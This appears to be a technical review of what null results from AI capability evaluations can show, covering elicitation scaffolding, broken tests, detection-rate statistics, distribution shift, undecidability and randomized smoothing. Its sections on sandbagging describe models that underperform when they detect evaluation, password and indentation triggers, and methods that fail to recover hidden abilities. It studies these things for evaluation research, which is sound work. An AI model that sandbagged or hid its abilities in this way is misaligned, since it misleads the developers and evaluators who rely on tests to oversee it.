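The example dates from 2024 and concerns models that are now several generations old. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 asked models to exploit buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single input string, without any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, considered this unrealistically difficult. Their Naptime scaffolding let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, over as many as 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand measured these scores for it:

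| Method | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Barnett and Thiergart treat the 5%, 71% and 100% as shares of vulnerabilities exploited, but these figures are average scores that include partial credit. This correction strengthens the example. Glazunov and Brand got only partial solutions from the original prompt, and they expected its score to level off at around 0.50 however many tries they allowed. If only full solutions had counted, a model that scored 1.00 with Naptime would have scored zero with the original prompt.

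Naptime did not help every model. After 20 tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with it and 0.19 with the original prompt, so low scores sometimes do reflect a lack of ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. In another set of tasks, they found an easy, unintended way for models to crash the program. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55, so a faulty test can also make a lower bound wrong. Google Project Zero (2024) later announced that Naptime had grown into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and that its agent had found an exploitable bug in SQLite, a widely used database.

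*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation (2026)* reports that letting models use more tokens, the units of text they read and write, substantially raised their scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and other domains. Newer models depend more on large token budgets, so evaluations that keep the same limit from one model to the next can increasingly understate what models can do.

According to *Beyond Success Rate (2026)*, success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rises with the money and tokens spent on each task, but by very different amounts for different models. On a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens DeepSeek's models used. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains (2026)* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens had almost no benefit for the models it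 tested on hacking tasks, and that successes came much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens.

These results are compatible because a larger token budget helps only a model that can use it. The developer could plot its model's success rate against the token budget to see whether the curve flattens. A flat curve would be evidence that more tokens do not help with the current scaffolding, but GPT-4 Turbo's results are a reason not to conclude more than that.

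Sometimes a model fails because the test is broken. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent (2026)* describes a test of GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of multiple-choice security questions. The benchmark limited each answer to five tokens, but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned error messages, and the grading program searched these for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the accuracy was 81.4%. Applying the statistics for failed attempts to the first result would have led to the conclusion, with high confidence, that the model's accuracy was below 1%, though the model had never answered a question. A score below that of random guessing is at least suspicious on a multiple-choice test, but guessing earns no points on intrusion tasks, so a broken test and an incapable model can both produce a score of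 zero.

### Models that underperform on purpose

So far we have assumed that the model is trying to succeed. If it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the same elicitation method can have one success rate when the model thinks it is being tested and another in use. The 3,000 failures bound only the success rate under testing. Adding attempts does not help, because the model would deliberately fail those too.

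To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that models can imitate less capable ones and, in constructed scenarios, behave strategically. It also describes how sandbagging could arise without any strategy by the model. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. Training a model to stop refusing requests might teach it to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. A developer might also deliberately train a model to fail tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions.

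Experimenters can give a model a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In *Propensities Please (2026)*, they tell the model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead to retraining that prevents this. They also instruct it to underperform covertly on such evaluations. They then compare its performance on harmless tasks with and without a label announcing a dangerous-capability evaluation. The paper notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is a shortfall from the model's true capability, which may be unknown. The unlabelled tasks provide a baseline in this experiment, but a developer testing for network intrusion has none, since a model that is hiding the ability may treat every intrusion task as a test.

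### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

Researchers can supply the missing baseline by hiding a capability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained strong models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. They then tried to restore the strong performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

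Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance in tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a weaker model often left performance far below what the password unlocked, however many the researchers used.

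Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones, recovered hidden abilities less reliably. It restored most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. A model that has failed 3,000 intrusion attempts would pose the same problem. In a later experiment by Jang and colleagues, models trained to strategically underperform resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on examples quickly restored the hidden abilities.

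*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and others, compared several methods for recovering hidden capabilities from password-locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), by Le, Tan and Williams-King, reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover capabilities in that comparison, but activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers that pass between a model's layers, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

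Le and colleagues then made steering work on multiple-choice questions by changing the operation. They compared a model's activations when it was answering honestly with those when it was sandbagging, and found the direction $v$, of length one, along which the two differed. In place of a fixed push, they set each activation $h$ to its honest position $t^*$ along that direction:

$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

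One method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance across 11 password-locked models. Another model was trained by reinforcement learning to answer incorrectly when the prompt indicated an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% without that cue and 4% with it, and the same method recovered 99% of the difference.

In one of the password-locked models, accuracy stayed low until Le and colleagues had moved the activations about 60% of the way to the honest position, and then rose steeply. An evaluator whose method moved them only halfway would have recovered almost none of the hidden capability and had no sign of being close to it.

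The method requires some examples of the model behaving honestly, and an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may not have any. The direction it finds also depends on how the researchers induced the sandbagging, so a direction found for a model prompted to sandbag did not work on one fine-tuned to do so. The method failed completely on models trained with circuit-breaking, which diverts activations at every pass through the network.

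In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that something was hidden. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners withheld that knowledge from the investigators in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues describe. A red team prepared two sandbaggers and three harmless models, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

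One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless it received a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool description used the usual four-space indentation. It performed normally when the indentation was two spaces. The red team also gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion.

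In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and probe activations, but not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and confidently recommended only Cedar, one of the other two, for deployment. Deception probes gave high readings on Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks (2026)*, which reviews later work, reports that probes still struggle to generalise across types of deception.

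In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed Cedar's sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, but an analysis after the game showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. A demonstration from a different task did not work against narrow sandbagging like Oak's.

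Recovering a hidden capability was easier than proving that a model had hidden one, because a single demonstration also raised the scores of some harmless models. One such model gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions. The difficulty of proof matters less to a developer that wants to know what the model can do, since it should count the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one. The developer that tested for network intrusion designed its own simulated networks and presumably knows how to break into them, so it could fine-tune the model on a few solutions and repeat the 3,000 attempts. If the model still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

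Fine-tuning still would not give a general upper bound on a model's capabilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals, and they decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team. Barnett and Thiergart note that fine-tuning needs examples, so evaluators cannot use it to elicit a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

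### What a stated attacker can elicit

If the concern is misuse, the developer can use the narrower bound that Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle, which limits only $C_A$ for a named attacker. Suppose the developer has a method $e^*$ at least as effective as anything the attacker can use, so that $p(e) \le p(e^*)$ for every $e$ in $E_A$. Then $C_A \le p(e^*)$. If the 3,000 failures came from $e^*$, the 0.1% bound also applies to the attacker's methods on the same family of tasks.

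The trials do not establish that inequality, so the developer has to argue for it. Its best argument is that it can do things the attacker cannot. Barnett and Thiergart mention testing a version of the model without safety training and fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. Le and colleagues cite work that uses tampering with a model's weights or activations to estimate an upper bound on its capabilities. Treating such an estimate as an upper bound on $C_A$ is justified only if the attacker cannot tamper with the model, and only if tampering works better than everything the attacker can do.

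This advantage disappears if the attacker obtains the weights. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. A claim about what outsiders can elicit therefore depends on the developer's security as well as its tests.

A model that fails a test may also succeed later, when people find better methods. Naptime appeared in the same year as CyberSecEval 2 and got its best buffer-overflow scores from a model that Meta had already tested. Attackers can keep inventing methods for as long as a released model remains available, so the developer would need either to predict their progress or to put an expiry date on its claim that the model lacks the capability.

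### How often would the test find a capability that is there?

The developer can also measure how good its procedure is at finding capabilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model why this matters. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, with the system's true level at $y_t$. Tests detect that the system has reached level $y$ at a rate $r(y)$, which they call the test sensitivity, and evaluators report the highest level they detect, $\hat{y}$. If tests never overstate the danger, the probability that the reported level is no higher than some value $y$ below $y_t$ is

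$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The reported level is therefore a lower bound, and on average it is too low. Evaluators will miss a system one unit past a danger threshold about 5% of the time if the sensitivity is a constant 3 per unit of severity, and 61% of the time if it is 0.5. Bova and colleagues warn that the error grows if systems advance into a range that existing tests cover poorly.

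The same formula gives an upper bound if the sensitivity is known. For constant $r$, the chance that the reported level falls short of the true one by $3/r$ or more is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the true level is at most $3/r$ above the reported one. This is the rule of three applied to severity instead of frequency. But the model is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues concede that the reliability of a real set of tests will usually be hard to quantify.

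A positive control, a model already known to have the capability, provides a way to measure it. Kaur defines $q_1$ as the probability that a testing procedure elicits the harm from an unacceptable model, and $q_0$ as the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. The second can be above zero because an acceptable model may still succeed occasionally, or because the grading rule makes mistakes. Each null result then provides evidence of

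$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unacceptable. Suppose a team of experts runs a campaign of attacks that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$, and $\log_2 9$ is 3.17 bits. A fixed list of prompts, comparing harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to provide as much.

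Interpreting a null result requires knowing the campaign's success rate against acceptable models as well as unacceptable ones. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of each, $\kappa$ is zero and a null result gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

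Measuring $q_1$ takes a fair number of control campaigns. If ten out of ten succeed, the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is $0.05^{1/10}$, or 74%. At that bound, and with $q_0$ at 10%, a null result provides only 1.8 bits of evidence. Raising the bound to 90% takes 29 successes out of 29. But one control run would probably have revealed the SecEval fault, since a model known to answer such questions would also have failed.

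An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one campaign, which counts here as a single trial. An independent second trial has to start afresh with a different operator or random seed. The developer's 3,000 attempts are enough to bound the success rate of one method, but as evidence about whether any method would work, they are closer to a single campaign.

Sandbagging breaks the calculation because the control model tries to succeed and the tested model may not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model hides its ability from every campaign. After $n$ failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio is no longer $(1/9)^n$ but

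$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^n}{0.9^n}.$$

The odds that the model is unacceptable then fall by much smaller factors:

| Failed campaigns | Without sandbagging | With a 10% chance of sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 81 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 729 | 7.2 |

The third campaign adds nothing because nearly all the remaining doubt by then concerns models that hide from every campaign, and another failure cannot rule those out. The factor falls slightly, because acceptable models sometimes trigger a false alarm and the hiding model never does. Kaur gives a general argument for such a limit. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test, the observations together cannot carry more information about its true state than that policy does.

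The 10% was an assumption that the failed campaigns do not test. The developer could run its procedure on models known to hide their abilities, such as password-locked copies of its own model, and measure how often it unlocks them. In the analysis after the auditing game, one demonstration unlocked both sandbaggers, but two successes out of two show only that the detection rate is at least 22%, at 95% confidence. Success on more locked copies would raise that bound, but only for the kind of lock the developer chose. Le and colleagues succeeded with all 11 of their password-locked models, but the same method failed when they added circuit-breaking to the password lock.

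## When do tests on some inputs say anything about other inputs?

If the developer's elicitation method is as good as any attacker's and the model is trying to succeed, the 3,000 failures limit the success rate to 0.1%, but only on tasks drawn from the developer's own family of simulated networks. Kaur sets three conditions for predicting a model's behaviour in use from its test results. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test items. More attempts on tasks from the same family help only with the first condition.

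### A region that the tests rarely reach

Suppose that one in 10,000 networks in the developer's family runs an old file server, and that the model always breaks into those networks and never into any others. Its chance of success on each test is one in 10,000, so it has a 74% chance of failing all 3,000 attempts. If it does, the developer reports that the success rate is at most 0.1%, which is correct. Then someone uses the model to attack a company where every network runs the old file server, and it succeeds every time.

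Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that testers rarely drove in snow but a buyer in a snowy region drives in it on nearly every trip. In the general version, a set of trigger inputs has probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in deployment. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe one.

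With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ or more, $n$ random tests all miss the triggers, and the evaluator then sees the same results from the unsafe model as from the safe one. Any estimate of the risk in deployment has to be the same for both, so it must be badly wrong for at least one. If average harm differs by $L$ between triggers and other inputs, Srivastava proves that the expected error for one of the two models is at least

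$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For the file servers, $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 and both $\delta$ and $L$ are 1. Every method of estimating the deployment success rate from 3,000 attempts therefore has an average error of at least 18 percentage points for at least one of the two models. The tests give some protection against larger regions, because 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of reaching a region whose probability is one in 1,000.

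This worst-case theorem gives no evidence that real models contain such regions. But a model that sandbags whenever it recognises a test would be an extreme case, because its trigger, the absence of testing, has probability zero in every evaluation.

Evaluators can improve their chances of finding triggers by using each answer to choose the next input, if the triggers have something in common. Srivastava also considers triggers scattered by a random hash function, so that each new input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has already seen. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, no strategy has more than a 30% chance of finding a trigger in 3,000 queries. However, Srivastava points out that triggers scattered like this should be just as rare in deployment, so they would rarely matter unless someone knew where they were. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,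 a designer could build a model that does harm only on inputs made with a secret key, and nobody without the key could feasibly discover this by querying the model.

### Limiting the shift

In the file-server example, some inputs were 10,000 times likelier in use than in testing. If the developer can justify a smaller limit on this factor, a weaker version of the bound survives. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in testing and in deployment, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model succeeds on it. If $Q(x) \le B\,P(x)$ for every input, then

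$$p_{\text{dep}} = \sum_x Q(x) f(x) \;\le\; B \sum_x P(x) f(x) = B\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

With $B = 50$, the developer's 0.1% becomes 5%. The inequality involves no further sampling, so the claim still has 95% confidence.

To see where the factor of 50 comes from, suppose old file servers appear in 1% of the test networks but in half of the networks in use. Only about 30 of the 3,000 attempts would have involved one, and with 30 failures we can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10% on such networks. If the model succeeds on 10% of them and on nothing else, its success rate in use is 5%.

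Getting back to 0.1% would take 150,000 failed attempts on the original family. If the developer knows the new mix of networks, it needs only 3,000 drawn from that mix, because $B$ is then 1.

The test record does not give $B$, though, and the inequality has to hold for every input. Knowing how common old file servers are gives the right factor only if the networks in use that have such servers are, on average, as easy to break into as the test networks that have them. If those in use are also badly configured, the true factor is larger.

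### Users who look for the worst input

An attacker who wants to break into a network can try different prompts until one works, then reuse and share that prompt. The attacker's input distribution then puts nearly all its probability on one input $x^*$, so $B$ has to be about $1/P(x^*)$ or more. Suppose the prompt has 20 words and the developer's test generator would have chosen each of them one time in ten. Then $P(x^*)$ is $10^{-20}$, and $B$ has to be about $10^{20}$ or more. If the generator could never have produced the prompt, no finite $B$ works.

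The bound is useless long before that. At around $B = 1{,}000$, it already allows a success rate in use of 100%. To justify any smaller figure, the developer would have to know which inputs attackers will find and how likely its own tests were to include them. If it knew that, it could test those inputs directly.

One partial remedy is to treat a whole attack campaign as a single trial, so that the test includes the search for a good prompt. The bound then covers campaigns by people like the testers. But the problem of shift returns, because $B$ now compares the testers with real attackers, some of whom have more time, different skills, or prompts that nobody had published at the time of the tests.

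### Several known environments

The problem is easier when the developer can list the environments where people will use the model. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) works out how many tests it takes to estimate a model's failure rate in each of $m$ known environments, so that all the estimates are within a margin $t$ of the truth at once, except with some small probability $\alpha$.

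If the environments have no inputs in common, the evaluator learns nothing about one environment from tests in another. The evaluator then needs on the order of $m/t^2$ tests, roughly as many as it takes to test each environment separately. Wu and colleagues show that estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment takes no fewer tests, because the evaluator does not know beforehand which environment that is.

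If the environments do overlap, one set of tests can serve them all. The evaluator draws inputs from a single distribution $q$ and, when estimating the rate in environment $p_i$, multiplies each result by $p_i(x)/q(x)$. An input that is twice as common in that environment as in the tests counts double. These weighted averages are correct on average, but they are noisy when a few inputs have very large weights. The chi-squared divergence measures this:

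$$\chi^2(p_i \,\|\, q) = \sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p_i(x)}{q(x)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Adding 1 to it gives the average weight of an input drawn from $p_i$. For any choice of $q$, some environment has the largest divergence, and the chi-squared radius $V$ is the smallest value to which a good choice of $q$ can bring that largest divergence. It therefore measures how well one test distribution can cover the whole family. The number of tests that suffices is on the order of

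$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\alpha)}{t^2}.$$

If a developer has 1,000 customers and no two of them have any type of network in common, the best test distribution is an even mixture, $V$ is 999, and sharing the tests saves nothing. If there is instead a common pool of network types and each customer uses half of them, all equally often, then spreading the tests evenly over the pool makes every weight 0 or 2, so $V$ is at most 1 however many customers there are. At $\alpha = 5\%$, going from 1,000 customers to a million then raises the number of tests by a factor of only about 1.7. Wu and colleagues prove that some logarithmic growth in the number of tests is unavoidable.

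They also prove that the dependence on $V$ is unavoidable, but the proof assumes a limit on how much more likely any input can be in an environment than in the tests. Without that limit, the divergence could be enormous even if the environment differed from the tests only on inputs so rare that the difference hardly affected the failure rate. They leave open whether another measure would avoid this problem.

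The chi-squared divergence is less useful for the developer's null result than the limit $B$. A margin of 0.1% makes $1/t^2$ equal to a million, because the formula covers failure rates of any size and not only very low ones. If the developer knows only the divergence between testing and deployment, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$p_{\text{dep}} \le p_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\chi^2\,p_{\text{test}}\,(1-p_{\text{test}})}.$$

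At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the 0.1% bound becomes about 3.3%. A limit of $B = 2$, which also holds in the shared-pool example, gives 0.2%. The chi-squared bound is much weaker because the divergence controls only an average. It allows for a region that makes up 0.1% of testing and about 3.3% of use, and the model might succeed on every input there.

Wu and colleagues extend their results to infinitely many environments, provided that each is close to at least one of a finite set. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments assign to any set of inputs. If the distance is 1%, success rates differ by at most one percentage point. The developer can therefore also repair its bound by adding the distance between testing and deployment, so a distance of 1% raises the bound from 0.1% to 1.1%. This works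 even if some inputs in use could never have appeared in the tests, as long as they make up no more than 1% of use. It fails against an attacker who sends only such an input, because the distance is then 100%.

All of these results assume that the evaluator knows the whole family of environments in advance. Wu and colleagues leave partly specified families for future work, but developers face this case whenever some of their users are attackers.

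### One bad input

A developer might want a stronger guarantee, that no input leads to a break-in. Wu and colleagues study what an evaluator can establish about such claims from black-box tests, which reveal only inputs and outputs. Their example is the Boolean circuit, a set of simple logic gates that turns a string of bits into a single bit, with 1 counting as a failure.

Suppose an evaluator receives one of two circuits, chosen by a fair coin toss. One always outputs 0. The other is faulty and outputs 1 only on a single secret string of 100 random bits. The faulty circuit needs fewer than 200 gates, since it only has to compare its input with the secret string. If the evaluator may query a quarter of all possible inputs, the queries have at most a 25% chance of including the secret string. If they miss it, both circuits output only zeros. However the evaluator decides between the circuits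 after seeing only zeros, its overall probability of error is at least three-eighths. A quarter of the inputs is $2^{98}$ queries, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion queries per second.

The theorem that Wu and colleagues prove is more general. For circuits with $n$ input bits, where $n$ is large enough, no evaluator can reliably count the failing inputs to within $M$ if the number of queries $T$ satisfies

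$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

This holds even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers, and even though $T$ may be far larger than the number of gates. The circuits are simple, but the evaluator cannot see inside them. Anyone who could inspect the faulty circuit's gates could read the secret string from them. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but do not prove any.

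A statistical bound on the faulty circuit's failure rate would still be true, because the circuit fails on random inputs with probability only $2^{-100}$. But it fails every time for a user who has the secret string.

### When a few tests are enough

Tests on some inputs can settle a claim about every input if the evaluator already knows enough about the system. Suppose the evaluator knows that the circuit computes a parity function, meaning that it outputs 1 when an odd number of bits in some fixed subset are 1. If the subset is empty, the circuit always outputs 0 and never fails. Otherwise, it fails on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem less than once in a million times. For the secret-string circuit, 20 zeros are almost no evidence that it never fails. They settle the question here only because the evaluator already knows that the circuit computes a parity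 function, which the 20 tests cannot establish.

Older work on image classifiers and similar systems found the same dependence. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, ask whether an evaluator can tell, by querying a classifier, how often a small change to an input would change its label. If the classifier splits a plane along an unknown straight line and the allowed changes form a diamond around the input, querying the centre and the four corners is enough to tell whether any allowed change would alter that input's label. This works because any line that cuts a piece off the diamond also cuts off a corner.

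If the allowed changes form a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line might cut off a sliver of the disc between the points that the evaluator tried. Ashtiani and colleagues relax the problem by letting the evaluator give either answer when the line misses the original disc but cuts a slightly larger one. The evaluator can then query the corners of a polygon that fits between the two discs. The closer the discs are in size, the more corners the polygon needs. No such relaxation helps with a classifier that gives a different label to one unknown point in the plane, which is the geometric version of the secret-string circuit.

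Ashtiani and colleagues use the term "witness set" for a set of inputs whose labels settle the question. The 3,000 intrusion tasks would be a witness set only if a model that failed all of them had to fail every other intrusion task too. The failures alone do not imply this, so someone would need to prove it from facts about the model, such as its architecture or weights.

### Does undecidability rule out a guarantee?

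Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, reach a more sweeping conclusion from the theory of computation. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that program $P$, run on input $x$, violates its specification within $s$ steps. Anyone can check one such case by running the program for $s$ steps. The two claims of interest are

$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\, \exists s\; \mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

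Logicians call the claim that some run contains a violation $\Sigma_1$, and the claim that no run does $\Pi_1$. One observed violation proves the first, but no finite list of runs without a violation proves the second when inputs and running time are unlimited. The same is true of claims that a capability is present or absent.

Kang and Kim then show that no method can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. Given a program $U$ known to violate the specification and any other program $e$, one can build a new program that first simulates $e$, without violating the specification, and then behaves like $U$ if the simulation ends. The new program is unsafe exactly when $e$ stops. A method that sorted all programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

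An AI attacker can't get round this, however well trained, by trying the most promising inputs first and giving up after a sensible number of failures. Kang and Kim prove that any such procedure reports "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it made only finitely many of these mistakes, someone could list them in a table and correct them, and the result would be the impossible method. A better attacker still finds more violations within the same budget, and the proof doesn't establish how common the missed programs are or whether the developer's model resembles any of them.

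There is a more basic difficulty in applying the theorem to a language model. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts inputs of 1,000 tokens. It has

$$(10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

possible inputs. If its weights are fixed and its output has a maximum length, every run ends. Even if the model picks its words at random, someone could in principle calculate the probability of every output for every input. Whether any of them violates a checkable specification is then a finite question with a definite answer. The same is true of an agent that uses tools, provided that its whole environment is finite and each attempt has a fixed computing budget, as in the intrusion tests.

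Kang and Kim concede that undecidability does not strictly apply to real machines, since a computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. They still treat safety as a $\Pi_1$ claim because no defender could check that many states. This describes the defender's position fairly, but the obstacle is now the number of cases rather than undecidability. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of the $10^{5{,}000}$ inputs.

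Some safe programs with unlimited memory have no proof of safety in a given formal theory, but a safe finite system always has one, because the complete list of its runs is a proof. Whether it also has a proof short enough to find and check depends on the system.

Even for unlimited programs, the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. Kang and Kim stress that engineers can still prove particular programs safe, usually by means of an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, is preserved by every step, and excludes a violation. For a lift, the invariant could be that the motor is off or there are at most five people on board. It holds at the start because the motor is off. Each step preserves it if the controller starts the motor only after counting five people or fewer with the doors shut, and opens the doors only after the motor has stopped.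 Checking these few steps covers every journey the lift will ever make, so nobody needs to follow the journeys themselves.

Kang and Kim conclude that developers should design a system containing an AI agent so that a proof of its safety exists before deployment, rather than build it first and then look for a proof. This is easier for the software around a model than for the model itself. Training adjusts billions of weights to improve performance, and we have no reason to expect the result to have a simple invariant that rules out break-ins. The secret-string circuit shows how much access to a system's internals could help a proof, but its gates are far easier to read than a language model's weights.

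A proof would also leave some risk. As with seL4, it covers only what its specification and its description of the system cover. Kang and Kim point out that it also depends on a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs and on a consistent formal theory.

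## What added mathematical structure makes a bound from finite work sound?

Twenty tests could settle whether a circuit ever fails, because the evaluator already knew that the circuit computed a parity function. A language model comes with no such formula, but evaluators may have other ways to connect the cases they examine to the ones they don't. They can choose the noise added to the inputs, read the model's output probabilities, or reason from its weights. The resulting theorems all have narrower conclusions than "the model cannot break into networks", and some concern only what a model outputs on given prompts, not what it can do.

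### Adding noise on purpose

Someone can often alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still change the label that an image classifier gives it. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, that resists small changes of this kind. The label that $g$ gives an image $x$ is the one that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of $x$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

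Each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $f$ returns its most common label with probability at least $\underline{p} > 1/2$, then $g$ gives that label to every image closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p} = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about 8 each.

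The proof works because moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that return the label 99% of the time around $x$, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. Its probability of returning the label falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

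which is 63% at a distance of 1 and reaches 50% at 1.16. Unlike a developer who moves from test networks to real ones, the researchers know exactly how far the two clouds differ, because they choose the noise. They need no assumption about $f$ at all.

Cohen and colleagues still had to estimate $\underline{p}$ by sampling. They ran $f$ on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then on 100,000 more to get a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If all $n$ copies get the same label, that bound is $0.001^{1/n}$, which is the null-result formula applied to agreement instead of failure. Reaching a bound of 0.99 takes 688 unanimous copies. The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. At the same noise level, 100,000 unanimous copies give a radius of 1.9, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million.

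The method treats $f$ as a black box, so it scales to large networks. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, taking 110 seconds per image. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images, and at a radius of 3 for 12%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this kind of noise certifies only round regions of the input space, and that other researchers have since proved negative results about smoothing.

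The guarantee applies only to $g$. The original classifier $f$ may still mislabel $x$ or an image very close to it, because any single point has zero probability under the noise, so $f$'s label there doesn't affect $g$. To have the guarantee in use, one therefore has to deploy $g$, which means running $f$ on many noisy copies of every image.

The guarantee also holds only within the radius, and a second photograph of the same object is usually much further away than 1.16. Even if someone successfully smoothed a language model, the certificate would establish only that its answer stays the same near one input. It would not show that the model lacks a capability, because the model could fail on every prompt near the tested one and succeed on a completely different one.

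### Verifying the network from its weights

Neural network verifiers analyze a network's weights, and their results have no error rate. An exact verifier decides whether any allowed change to an input would change the network's output. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and worked at that size only on networks whose training limited what they could learn.

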